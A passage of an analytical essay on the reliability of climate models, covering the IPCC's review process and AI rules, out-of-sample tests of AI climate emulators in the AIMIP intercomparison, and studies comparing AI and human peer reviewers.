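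The conference paper *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) treats the hot models as a new test of Lenhard and Winsberg's argument, and notes that understanding why they failed is not easy. Zhu's group largely explained the failure of CESM2. They replaced the new cloud schemes with older versions and traced the excessive cooling to the schemes for cloud droplets and ice formation. They then found that the code inappropriately capped the number of ice particles in a cloud. When they removed the cap and made the model calculate these cloud processes in shorter time steps, the simulated ice age became much more realistic and the model's sensitivity fell to about 4 °C. The cap is the kind of hidden fix that worried Lenhard and Winsberg, but people who knew the model could find it. The group's diagnosis does not explain the other hot models, which have different code.

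The IPCC published its Sixth Assessment in August 2021, before that diagnosis appeared. Earlier assessments had based their projections of global temperature largely on the spread of the models. The Sixth instead combined the model projections with observed warming and with the IPCC's judgement that climate sensitivity was likely between 2.5 and 4.0 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. For the highest emissions scenario, it projected that warming would very likely be 3.3 to 5.7 °C by the last two decades of this century, relative to 1850–1900.

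A program could have ranked the models by how well they matched recent warming, but deciding to give the poor performers less weight meant answering a serious objection. Natural variation, or an unusual pattern of warming in the Pacific Ocean, might have held temperatures down for a few decades, so a model that overestimated recent warming could still be right about the long run. Evidence from past climates helped the IPCC answer this objection because it did not depend on those decades. The question is still open, since James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2023 that past climates imply a climate sensitivity of about 4.8 °C, well above the IPCC's likely range.

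The correction also helped only researchers who knew about it. Anyone can still download the raw CMIP6 output, and in 2022 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned in *Nature* that researchers who averaged all the models would overstate future warming. The rainfall group could also overstate warming if it took its warming estimate from one of the hot models, and a reviewer who checked only the group's arithmetic would not notice the error.

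### What IPCC review adds

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess thousands of papers. Experts review the first draft of each report, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the final version. Delegates from member governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

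A journal editor picks a few reviewers, but anyone who declares relevant expertise can register to comment on a draft IPCC report. The report's authors must respond to every comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and responses after the report is finished. Review editors, who did not write the chapter, check that its authors have dealt with the comments properly. Authors also have to weigh papers that contradict one another, which a journal reviewer with a single manuscript may not have to do.

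The Sixth Assessment, the latest to be completed, received almost 200,000 comments: 78,007 on its physical science report, 62,418 on its impacts and adaptation report, and 59,212 on its report on reducing emissions. Many, however, concerned wording or missing references.

Authors may receive many review comments and still not take the important ones seriously. The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the claim stayed in, and the IPCC had to disown it in January 2010. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, examined the IPCC's procedures that year and found that the authors had not adequately considered some of the comments. Those comments would have been counted as handled, even though the authors had not given an answer that would satisfy someone who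 knew about glaciers.

### Rules on AI for the Seventh Assessment

The IPCC has a strong motive to use AI because its authors can no longer read everything relevant, even in narrow fields. In background material for its 2026 workshops on methods, the IPCC (2026) notes that about as many new climate studies now appear each year as it assessed in its first four cycles combined.

The IPCC has set detailed rules on AI use for one report so far, the *Special Report on Climate Change and Cities*, which will be the first product of the seventh cycle. Authors may use AI for tasks such as searching the literature, translating and organising data, if they document and verify the results. They should not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. A seven-page table sorts uses into permitted, permitted with caution, and prohibited. Each chapter's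 authors must declare their use of AI on a form, and staff will check all submitted material for AI use. The authors remain fully responsible for their text.

In October, governments agreed on "a new process to ensure the appropriate application and use of artificial intelligence" for the IPCC's work as a whole, according to an IPCC statement quoted in Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that at the same meeting, in Addis Ababa, they failed for the sixth time running to agree when to publish the main reports of the Seventh Assessment. In December they postponed that decision again, until their next in-person meeting.

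The workshop material also lists problems that a ban on AI-written text would not solve. IPCC authors use expert judgement to rate their confidence in each main finding, and the IPCC asks how to stop that judgement from shifting to whoever is most comfortable with AI tools. It also asks at what stage there would be too much AI output for people to check properly. If a program screens the literature and leaves out a paper, the authors may be able to cite only statistical patterns as the reason. Because companies keep replacing their AI models, someone who questions a finding in 2029 may be unable to repeat the search that produced it in 2026.

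## How AI climate models behave outside their training data

Jiang Zhu's group repaired CESM2 by finding a cap on ice particles in its cloud code. Nobody can correct a neural network that way, but critics can still test one by changing its inputs and judging its outputs. Climate scientists have begun to organise such tests.

### How the models learn and run

ACE2, a model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), learned the behaviour of the whole atmosphere from ERA5. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, describe how it works. It represents the air in eight layers, on a grid with cells one degree across, and its training repeats four steps many times:

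1. The program takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment from ERA5, along with the sunlight, sea surface temperature, sea ice and carbon dioxide of that time.
2. The network calculates a state for six hours later.
3. The program compares this with ERA5's state for that time and works out the average squared error.
4. It adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error.

To simulate a climate, researchers give the trained network one starting state and then use each output as the next input. They keep supplying the sunlight, sea temperatures and other outside conditions from records. A 46-year run takes more than 67,000 six-hour steps. An error that cooled the air by a thousandth of a degree at each step would hardly matter in a single six-hour forecast, but would add up to 67 degrees by the end of the run unless something offset it. Rucker and colleagues point out that a network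 that makes good short forecasts may therefore not simulate a climate well.

Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid model. Its dynamical core solves the equations for large-scale air movements, as in a conventional climate model, while a neural network replaces the parametrizations for thunderstorms and other small processes. During training, the core and the network run forward together for six hours to five days, and the program adjusts the network to bring the result closer to ERA5. A critic can therefore examine NeuralGCM's equations of motion as she would those of a physics-based model, but she cannot examine its treatment of thunderstorms in the same way.

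### The AIMIP experiment

Nikolay Koldunov and Christian Lessig proposed an intercomparison of AI climate models in late 2024. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports its first results, for eight models from six groups. The organisers copied the design of AMIP, the 1989 project that compared physics-based models of the atmosphere. Each group trained its models only on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014, then ran them from October 1978 to the end of 2024 using observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The last ten years were the out-of-sample test.

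Each group ran its model five times with small variations, to show how much the results depended on chance. On most measures of average error, runs of the same model differed only slightly compared with the error itself. The groups also published their code and output, and used the file formats of the physics-based intercomparisons so that climate scientists could apply their existing tools. Henn and colleagues included CM4, a physics-based model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), for comparison.

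One model, DLESyM from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, did not fully meet the rules. Its developers submitted a version they had already trained on data from 1983 to mid-2016. That data included a year and a half of the ten test years, which may have helped the model, but lacked the years 1979 to 1982.

This is easier than projecting the future, because the organisers supplied the sea temperatures and no model had to predict how fast the ocean would warm. To use one of these models for the 2060s, the rainfall group would need future sea temperatures from another source, probably a physics-based model.

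### Carbon dioxide as a clock

AIMIP's organisers did not allow the models to use carbon dioxide as an input in these runs, because its concentration has risen so steadily that a network can use it to identify the date. It was around 365 parts per million during the strong El Niño of 1997–98, for example, and has since risen far above that. A network could learn to associate 365 parts per million with that winter's weather. It would then reproduce the winter well without having learned how a warm Pacific affects the atmosphere, and the association would be useless for any later year.

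The AI models were not given carbon dioxide levels, which also affect the climate. The original AMIP left them out too, but physics-based models now usually receive changing greenhouse gas levels in such runs, so CM4 received an input that the AI models did not. The AI models could still pick up some of the effect indirectly. Sea temperatures have risen along with greenhouse gases, so a network can learn changes that accompany a warmer sea, whether or not the warmer sea causes them.

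ACE2.1-ERA5, the version of ACE2 in AIMIP, underestimated the warming of recent decades. A similar version that received carbon dioxide levels as an input had reproduced that warming, so Henn and colleagues think the missing input is the likely reason. The similar version may have learned how carbon dioxide traps heat, or only that high carbon dioxide levels coincide with warm years. Researchers cannot tell which from the historical record, because carbon dioxide and temperature rose together. They could run the network with the sea temperatures of 2014 and the carbon dioxide levels of 1980, but because that combination never occurred, they would need to know from physics what the result should be. Schmidt and colleagues say that physics-based models are better suited to such counterfactual questions, because scientists can change one process or influence directly.

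### Results for the years on record

Most of the AI models had smaller average errors than CM4 for 1979 to 2014, at the surface and higher in the atmosphere. Most also did slightly better at reproducing how temperature and rainfall respond to El Niño. The AI models have very different designs, so it is less likely that one lucky choice explains the result.

However, the comparison favours the AI models because Henn and colleagues measured every error against ERA5. The AI models had trained on ERA5, whereas CM4's developers had not fitted their model to it. A smaller error therefore partly reflects closer imitation of ERA5, including its mistakes. This matters most for rain, which in ERA5 has increased in a belt across the central tropical Pacific. The AI models mostly failed to reproduce this increase, and CM4 reproduced only part of it. Henn and colleagues note that the mismatch may not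 be a fault in CM4, since ERA5's rainfall trends do not fully match observational records.

The errors generally grew in the test decade, when most of the AI models were too cold. ACE2.1-ERA5, NVIDIA's cBottle-1.3 and the University of Maryland's MD-1.5 v0.9 underestimated the observed warming the most. ACE2.1-ERA5 and MD-1.5 were also the least accurate on the warming trend in their training years. CM4 followed that earlier trend well, but its run ended in 2014, so this experiment can't be used to compare it with the AI models in the test decade.

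The models also tended to underestimate day-to-day variation in most quantities, typically by 2 to 10 per cent. Daily rainfall, however, varied too much over most wet regions in every model that supplied it except DLESyM, and also in CM4. A group studying the heaviest winter storms would have to check for both problems in its own basin, because a model with a good global average could still have them there.

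Rucker and colleagues tested ACE2 and NeuralGCM on regional trends from 1981 to 2014, and some results favoured these AI models over physics-based ones. They ran each AI model 37 times and checked whether ERA5's trend fell within the middle 90 per cent of the runs. Physics-based models warmed the upper tropical troposphere too much, as John Christy had long alleged, while both AI models matched ERA5 there. ACE2 also reproduced the pattern of warming with height in the northern middle latitudes better than NeuralGCM did, even though ACE2 has no equations of motion.

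These results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions because all the years in question were in NeuralGCM's training data, and more than half were in ACE2's. Rucker and colleagues did find that the match in the upper tropical air also held in years outside the training data. But both models underestimated the rise in extreme heat in the US Southwest, and neither reproduced the drying of arid regions. Rucker and colleagues suggest that the models need a better representation of land, which neither simulates explicitly.

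### Warming the sea by 2 and 4 degrees

The test decade was only modestly warmer than the years before it. To see how the models would behave in a much warmer world, AIMIP's organisers asked the groups to repeat the runs with sea surface temperatures raised everywhere by 2 °C, and then by 4 °C. Climate scientists already use this test for physics-based models, and CM4's developers had published a 4 °C run.

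No observations exist for such a world, but scientists have good reason to expect the land to warm more than the sea. Over a warmer sea, condensing water vapour warms the air several kilometres up more than the air at the surface. Winds spread this extra warmth over the land. Rising air over dry land has less vapour to condense, so the air near the ground has to warm by about as much as the air high above it. CM4 behaves this way, and the land has also warmed faster than the sea in the historical record.

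The AI models gave very different answers:

| Model | Developer | Design | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the sea was warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Ai2 | Fully learned, six-hour steps | Too weak | Cooled |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Fully learned, generates snapshots of the weather for given sea temperatures | Too weak | Cooled |
| MD-1.5 v0.9 | University of Maryland | Fully learned, one-month steps | Too weak | Cooled |
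| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather team | Fully learned from daily averages | Closer to ERA5 | Warmed, without the extra warming expected over land |
| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | Fully learned, six-hour steps | Closer to ERA5 | Warmed more than the sea |
| NeuralGCM and NeuralGCM-HRD | Google | Hybrid | Closer to ERA5 | Warmed more than the sea |

NeuralGCM-HRD uses the same simulated atmosphere as NeuralGCM but produces its output on a finer grid. NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM came fairly close to CM4. The three models that cooled the land, which Henn and colleagues call implausible, also warmed too little over the ocean, where the organisers had set the surface temperature. Rainfall results also varied widely, though most models produced more rain in the wettest parts of the tropics, as CM4 did.

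The three models that cooled the land had also most underestimated the warming in the test decade. Eight models, some of them closely related, are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a critic should check how a model's climate changes over time before checking its average error. This check would not have caught every failure, because the two ArchesWeather models followed the recent warming fairly well and still missed the difference between land and sea.

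NeuralGCM-HRD, which includes equations of motion, and DLESyM, which does not, both did well in unfamiliar conditions. A model may therefore not need these equations to stay realistic in such conditions.

### How much the warmed runs can prove

CM4 is itself a model and can be wrong, so agreement with it shows only that two models behave alike. This is a serious limitation when judging the exact amount of warming. It matters less for the three models that simulated cooling over land, because theory and observation also support the expectation that land would warm.

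Another caveat is that the models treat land differently. Sea surface temperature has no value over land, but many networks need a number in every grid cell, so developers fill the gaps. cBottle-1.3 uses a constant 290 kelvin (about 17 °C) in every land cell. When the organisers warmed the sea, these values stayed the same, so the network received a sharp contrast between land and sea that was absent from its training data. DLESyM's developers instead estimated the land values from the nearest sea and warmed them along with the sea temperatures.

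DLESyM was the only model given warmer values over land as well as sea, so its good result may partly reflect the land warming its developers supplied. Its design encourages the network to ignore the filled-in land values but doesn't force it to. Its developers could measure how much these values affect the result by rerunning the model with only the sea warmed.

Filled-in values cannot explain all the results. ACE2.1-ERA5 needs none and still cooled the land, while the ArchesWeather models kept theirs constant and did not cool it. Henn and colleagues conclude that other features of the networks must also play a part, but they do not identify them, so their experiment can show which models fail but not what to repair.

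The test is also artificial, because the real ocean will warm more in some places than in others. For this reason, *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) criticises studies that rely on uniform warming. Henn and colleagues themselves warn that failure under such extreme conditions may be a poor guide to a model's usefulness in a climate close to today's. A scientist studying last decade's storms could reasonably use a model that fails the test, but the rainfall group should not use one for the 2060s.

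### A past climate with a known answer

A simulated climate of the past avoids some of these problems. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (Subel and Zanna, 2026) tests neural networks that simulate the ocean. The reference is a CESM2 simulation of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit differed from today's, changing how much sunlight each season received. CESM2 is one of the hot models, but that does not matter here because the test is whether a network can reproduce what CESM2 does.

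Subel and Zanna trained a network on about 290 years of CESM2's pre-industrial ocean, then gave it the winds, heat and sunlight of the mid-Holocene simulation and compared the ocean it predicted with CESM2's. Earth's orbit differed from the one in the training data, but almost all the temperatures and salt levels were within the training range. In any region, at most 0.01 per cent of the values fell outside that range, compared with up to 0.7 per cent in a simulation of strong warming, so extreme values could not explain a failure in this test.

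The network reproduced the seasons well. In the upper 500 metres of the Pacific, its pattern of seasonal change had a correlation of 0.87 with CESM2's, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Two simpler methods, which calculated the ocean's state directly from conditions at its surface, reached only 0.13 and 0.27. The network had therefore learned something about how the ocean changes from one month to the next, although the changes it produced were only about two-thirds of the correct size.

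The network did much worse on slow changes. After 150 simulated years, the correlation for the long-term temperature change in the upper kilometre was 0.44 in the Pacific and 0.03 in the Atlantic. The network missed a widespread cooling that built up gradually in CESM2. Subel and Zanna did not try to assess it below one kilometre because the deep ocean is still an unsolved problem. This gap matters for projections because the deep ocean takes up heat for centuries.

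The usual measure of quality was also a poor guide in this study. Developers save copies of a network during training and commonly keep the one with the lowest error on withheld data. Most copies here had similar errors, between 0.18 and 0.36 °C, but they differed greatly in how well they reproduced the mid-Holocene. Across four training runs, the relation between error and success was sometimes strong and sometimes weak, and in the Atlantic its direction varied between runs.

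Two of those runs used pre-industrial data, and in both the network became less accurate for the mid-Holocene late in training. In the Pacific, average correlations fell to 0.21 and 0.12 after reaching as high as about 0.7. Subel and Zanna noticed this decline only because they had a mid-Holocene reference to compare against, and they reported results from a copy saved earlier in training. Using the test itself to choose which stage of training to report may make the network look somewhat better than it is, though they say that they did not pick the best copy for any region. A developer who projects the 2060s has no such reference for detecting a similar decline.

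### How errors grow as conditions change

Two bad results might come from unlucky tests. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues looked for a general relation between how unfamiliar the conditions are and how much worse a model performs. They say that a large proportion of studies of learned climate models include no test outside the training conditions, and that most of the others use three scenarios or fewer.

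One study used the seasons as a substitute for climate change, because summer air is warmer and moister than the winter air a network was trained on, while the laws of physics stay the same. To test this substitute, the study trained up to 200 small networks to estimate monthly rainfall from ERA5. In three of the four regions tested, networks that handled the change from the cool to the warm season better also tended to do better when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025.

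They then studied networks that calculate the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes inside a larger climate model. They trained 336 of them, each on one season in one region, and tested each on the other three seasons. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the season being tested. For example, if a network trained on winter has an error of 3 in summer and one trained on summer has an error of 2, the ratio is 1.5, meaning the error is 50% larger in the unfamiliar season. For every type of network they tried, this ratio generally rose as conditions became less like those in training.

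Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training data. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested components of a model rather than whole-atmosphere models such as NeuralGCM. Their results do show that the problem affects more than one design and is not limited to cases where the sea warms uniformly.

They also compared the networks with a set of physical formulas for sunlight and heat radiation at the surface, which had only 38 adjustable numbers. The formulas lost much less accuracy in unfamiliar seasons, but they were less accurate than the networks in the season used for fitting. The researchers then built separate networks for clear and cloudy skies and gave each only the physically relevant inputs. This version lost less accuracy in unfamiliar seasons than the other networks and was more accurate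 than the formulas. The result supports Durán's view that scientific grounding is one sign of reliability, because knowledge of the physics improved performance where past accuracy was a poor guide.

### Criticism from outside the model

These experiments give the reliability view considerable support. Critics found serious faults in opaque models by testing them in new conditions, without reading any of the networks' internal numbers. Repeated success in familiar conditions cannot replace such tests.

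Besides comparing a network's outputs with a reference, critics can change its inputs one at a time, as Stephen Schneider advised for climate models. When Subel and Zanna changed only the east–west wind, their network predicted cooling in a band of the Southern Ocean north of about 52° south. When they changed only the heat entering the sea, it predicted warming near 60° south. Both effects appear in the full response of the climate model CESM2. The network's responses to the separate changes added up almost exactly to its response to all of them together. This is suspicious near the poles, where sea ice makes the real ocean respond in less simple ways. Subel and Zanna could not confirm the suspicion because nobody had run CESM2 with one change at a time.

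They also tested whether the network's errors arose because it received no information about rain, rivers or melting ice. They trained another network with fresh water as an input, and its results improved in some oceans but worsened in the Southern Ocean. Replacing the mid-Holocene fresh water with the pre-industrial amount made almost no difference, so they ruled out the missing input as the main cause. Proposing a cause and trying to show that it is wrong is ordinary scientific criticism, and it worked here even though the network was opaque.

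At every stage, however, the critics needed to understand the climate. AIMIP's organisers withheld carbon dioxide because they had seen models misuse it. Nobody could calculate an error score for simulations with the sea 4 degrees warmer, so somebody had to recognise that the land should not cool. Once scientists write that expectation down, a program can check any number of models against it. A language model might also find it in the published literature and suggest the test. None of these studies examined whether an AI system could have designed the tests or judged the results, so they cannot show that human critics are irreplaceable.

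The need for understanding also doesn't prove the accountability view by itself, since a critic could understand the physics without having to answer to anyone. But responsibility did play a part. According to the paper's list of contributions, Brian Henn trained and ran ACE2.1-ERA5 and also compared all the models, so he had a motive to present his own model favourably. The paper nevertheless lists it among those that cooled the land. Developers of rival models were co-authors, and the data are open to anyone who doubts the analysis. Ortmann's version of the reliability view requires trustworthy testers of this kind.

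Koskinen's worry about less absurd mistakes also remains. Any climate scientist would notice land that cools when the sea warms, an absurd error like labelling a seagull as a toaster. But a network that produces the right pattern at two-thirds of the right strength, as Subel and Zanna's did, would look reasonable without CESM2 for comparison. If the rainfall group's model had the same fault, no reviewer would see anything strange in the projection, and the water authority might build its dam too low.

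### Who uses these models

Climate scientists have so far made little practical use of AI climate models. Schmidt and colleagues examined the 60 papers that had cited the original ACE2 publication by 15 June 2026. Only two used the model to produce new knowledge about the climate. Of the rest, 33 mentioned it without using it, 12 used it for benchmarking, 8 introduced new models and 5 were reviews.

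The count covers little more than a year after ACE2 appeared in a journal, and scientists need time to test a tool before they rely on it. Mu-Ting Chien and colleagues, for example, first checked that ACE2 reproduces reasonably well how tropical cyclones depend on the conditions around them. In a later paper, one of the two practical ones, they used it to study how a type of atmospheric wave affects cyclone formation, and found a more robust relationship in the simulations than in observations.

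Schmidt and colleagues attribute part of the hesitation to a lack of trust. Climate scientists often do not know what an AI model assumes or where it stops working, and they may prefer familiar models whose faults they understand. The AIMIP results give some grounds for this caution. Schmidt and colleagues also argue that AI models cannot generalise well enough to a changing climate because they do not explicitly represent feedbacks, such as the extra sunlight the ocean absorbs when sea ice melts. Better test results would therefore not remove every objection to using AI models for projections.

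The other practical paper shows where the models may already be useful. Christopher Paciorek and Daniel Cooley used a very large number of simulated years to estimate how often extremely heavy rain and extreme temperatures occur. Observations cover too few years to include many such events, and a physics-based model would take far longer to simulate enough of them. A water authority could use a similar method to estimate how likely a dangerous storm is in today's climate, if someone had checked the model against gauges in its basin. The estimate would help the authority judge whether the present dam is safe now, though it would still need other evidence about the 2060s.

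## Whether AI reviewers find the errors that matter

AIMIP's organisers could say in advance roughly how a good climate model should respond to a warmer sea. Researchers who test AI reviewers seldom have such a reference, so most ask people, or another AI system, which of two reviews is better. The answer depends on what the judge values. A review of the rainfall paper could be clear, full of useful suggestions and correct in every criticism, yet still miss the wind-blown snow and let a false projection through. The evidence that readers like AI reviews is good, but the evidence on how often the criticisms are correct is mixed, and there is very little on whether AI reviewers detect false results.

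### Which reviews readers prefer

King and Worthington report the most one-sided result. Their experiment used all 124 eligible papers submitted to rapidPeer between 2019 and 2026, along with 134 human reviews, because ten papers had two reviewers. rapidPeer pays its reviewers well and asks them to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half to help the author revise it. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent rated their review's quality as high or very high. The human reviews compared with the AI's were therefore probably better than those most journals receive.

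Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it received the manuscript and the same instructions as the human reviewers. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web, which it did about twelve times per review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews. King and Worthington chose a model from another company so that the judge would not be related to the reviewer.

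GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair, according to Inside Higher Ed, and the AI reviews had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods, weaknesses and sources. GPT-5.5 might have preferred the AI reviews for their style, so King and Worthington also tested human reviews rewritten in that style. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews still did better after this change, and also when only reviews of similar length were compared. But GPT-5.5 and Claude may favour similar content in a review, and rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style would not remove that bias.

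Human judges are a better check on this, but there were few of them. Three former journal editors each read ten pairs of reviews, without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, or 87 per cent. If the judgements were independent, a standard calculation would put the editors' true rate of preference between 69 and 96 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 30 judgements concern only ten pairs. The editors probably did prefer the AI reviews, but ten pairs are too few to show how widely this holds.

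Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls the paper provocative but thinks it doesn't support its main claims. Musgrave also had Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, review the paper, and its mostly critical report recommended major revision. If AI reviews are as good as King and Worthington say, that report deserves some weight.

The experiment also assessed the reviews as help for authors, because rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard. Turner accepts that AI reviews may help authors well, but wants an accountable person to decide what to publish. King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved after revision, or how switching journals to AI reviews would affect science as a whole.

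AAAI-26 added AI reviews to the human ones, and its organisers asked authors and committee members what they thought of them. Baumann and colleagues report that respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including raising points that nobody had considered. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that respondents also rated the AI reviews above human ones at identifying technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. These opinions are compatible, since a reviewer who makes many technical claims can be both right more often and wrong more often than one who makes few. The survey cannot show how the correct claims compare with the mistaken ones, because it recorded opinions, and authors are not impartial judges of criticism of their own papers.

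The ICLR 2025 study, in which an AI agent commented on human reviews, had a stronger design because it assigned the feedback to reviewers at random. The 27 per cent who revised their reviews in response adopted more than 12,000 suggestions, according to PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser*, and the revised reviews were typically 80 words longer than those of the control group. Experts who did not know which reviews had received AI help found the assisted ones clearer and more informative. Reviewers chose whether to revise, however, so those who did may have been more conscientious to begin with. A clearer review also does not necessarily identify more errors. According to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), James Zou, one of the researchers, found that AI is very good at spotting gaps but that judgement calls still need people.

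King and Worthington cite two smaller studies at journals with conflicting results. In a comparison on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points of substance than ChatGPT did. In a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews an AI had written rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The results could both be right, because the first study examined what the reviews contained and the second recorded what editors thought of them. An editor might well prefer an orderly review that makes fewer distinct points.

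Length, clarity and an editor's approval are indirect signs of a good review. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* argues that developers of AI review tools should state what they assume these signs show about scientific quality in a particular decision. For the rainfall paper, the assumption would be that a reviewer who writes clearly about the statistics will also notice a fault in the gauges. None of these preference studies tested an assumption like this.

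### How often the criticisms are correct

Another common test compares an AI system's scores with human scores. In *Just Ask the Model*, GPT-5 Pro rated 60 economics and social science working papers, and its ratings agreed with experts' ratings about as well as the experts agreed with one another. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites a similar result for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was calibrated on ICLR 2025 reviews. But Baumann and colleagues tested AI reviewers on ICLR 2026 papers and found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores.

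Even close agreement would prove little about errors, because two reviewers can give a paper the same score for different reasons and both miss its main fault. Kim and colleagues therefore asked 45 specialist scientists to judge criticisms one at a time. The specialists spent 469 hours on reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences. Each had published reviews and a public pre-review manuscript, so the AI systems could read the same version as the human reviewers.

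The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. They worked as agents that could open supplementary files, figures and computer code, and could search the web except for the publisher's own sites. Kim and colleagues divided the human and AI reviews into 2,960 single criticisms and gave them to scientists from the relevant subfields, who rated each one in up to three stages:

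1. **Correctness.** Is the criticism clear, and does the problem really exist in the paper? If not, the rating stops here.
2. **Significance.** A criticism scores 2 if acting on it would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if it is marginal, such as a typing error, and 0 if the reviewer should have left it out. A score of 0 ends the rating.
3. **Evidence.** Has the reviewer given enough support for the criticism?

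A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has enough evidence.

One of the papers projected future air pollution in China using output from the CMIP6 climate models. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that these models are known to underestimate fine-particle pollution where it is heavy, and that the authors had not corrected for this. But the manuscript described how they had calibrated the modelled pollution against observations from 2012 to 2017, and gave the equation. The scientist who rated the objection first had to check whether it was correct, and because it was not, the rating ended at that stage.

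If the manuscript had left out the calibration, the objection would probably have scored 2 for significance, because an uncorrected bias could have affected all the projections. The scientist would then have considered the evidence, which was one quotation from the manuscript and a mention of "multiple studies" that the AI did not name. A strict rater might have found this insufficient.

The table gives averages across papers. For each paper, the scientist who rated the criticisms also chose the best and worst of its human reviewers.

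| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 clearly beat the top-rated human, while the other two AI reviewers' small leads could be due to chance. About 14 to 18 per cent of the AI reviewers' criticisms were incorrect, compared with 8 per cent of the top-rated human's. The AI reviewers still scored higher overall because their correct criticisms more often concerned something important. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human one in 49 per cent of cases, and those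 of the other two in just under a third.

The percentages may overstate how well the AI reviewers did, because they could make no more than five criticisms per paper. A reviewer limited to five points will choose the best ones, while the human reviewers could add as many small requests as they liked. Kim and colleagues, however, regard the limit as a handicap for the AI reviewers. The top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. An author who wanted to hear about every serious problem would have learned more from the human reviewer, but would have had to read more than twice as many criticisms.

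The evidence ratings also favour the AI reviewers, because their prompt required them to support each criticism with quotations, which human reviewers do not usually do.

A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms to test how far the ratings depended on the rater. The two scientists agreed on correctness 86 per cent of the time. Most criticisms were correct, so the two would have agreed about 80 per cent of the time even if each had marked 89 per cent of them correct at random (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). They agreed on significance only 60 per cent of the time, so even people who know a subfield often disagree about which errors matter.

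King and Worthington found the opposite on accuracy. Their AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Their AI reviewer was a later model, which may explain part of the difference. They also checked each review's claims against the manuscript, a method that catches false statements about the paper but not unreasonable demands. Such demands were among the most common complaints from the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues.

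### What the AI reviewers missed

Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about the AI reviewers' faults into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 comments, was not knowing a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper gave outsiders too little detail to reproduce its analysis. This was true, but the scientist assessing the comment called it irrelevant, because research teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internal and nobody expects them to publish it.

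Longino's case for outside critics suggests that some of the AI reviewers' apparent mistakes about field norms may be fair criticism of those norms. A newcomer might reasonably ask, for example, why CERN's physicists do not publish more. A scientist from the same field is badly placed to judge whether such an objection is ignorant or perceptive. Even so, an author who receives dozens of these comments will lose time.

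In another 46 comments, the complaint was that demands were too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper. In 37 cases, the AI reviewer had said the paper lacked something it contained, as with the air-pollution calibration. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the number of files an agent has to read. When its context window fills up, the agent summarises what it has read and can lose details it needs later.

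The scientists also made 132 favourable comments. The largest group, 45, praised statistical and methodological rigour, and 28 praised the AI reviewers' reading of the submitted code. In a paper that used neural networks to calculate how electrons behave in solids, GPT-5.2 found that the central formula differed between the text and the algorithm, so readers could not tell which version the researchers had run. None of the other reviewers had checked this. The scientist who commented on this review was impressed and admitted to not reading code regularly, because it takes too long.

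This ability could help climate scientists find faults like the cap on ice particles in CESM2. But a climate model's code is very long, and these AI reviewers lost track of material in ordinary supplementary files.

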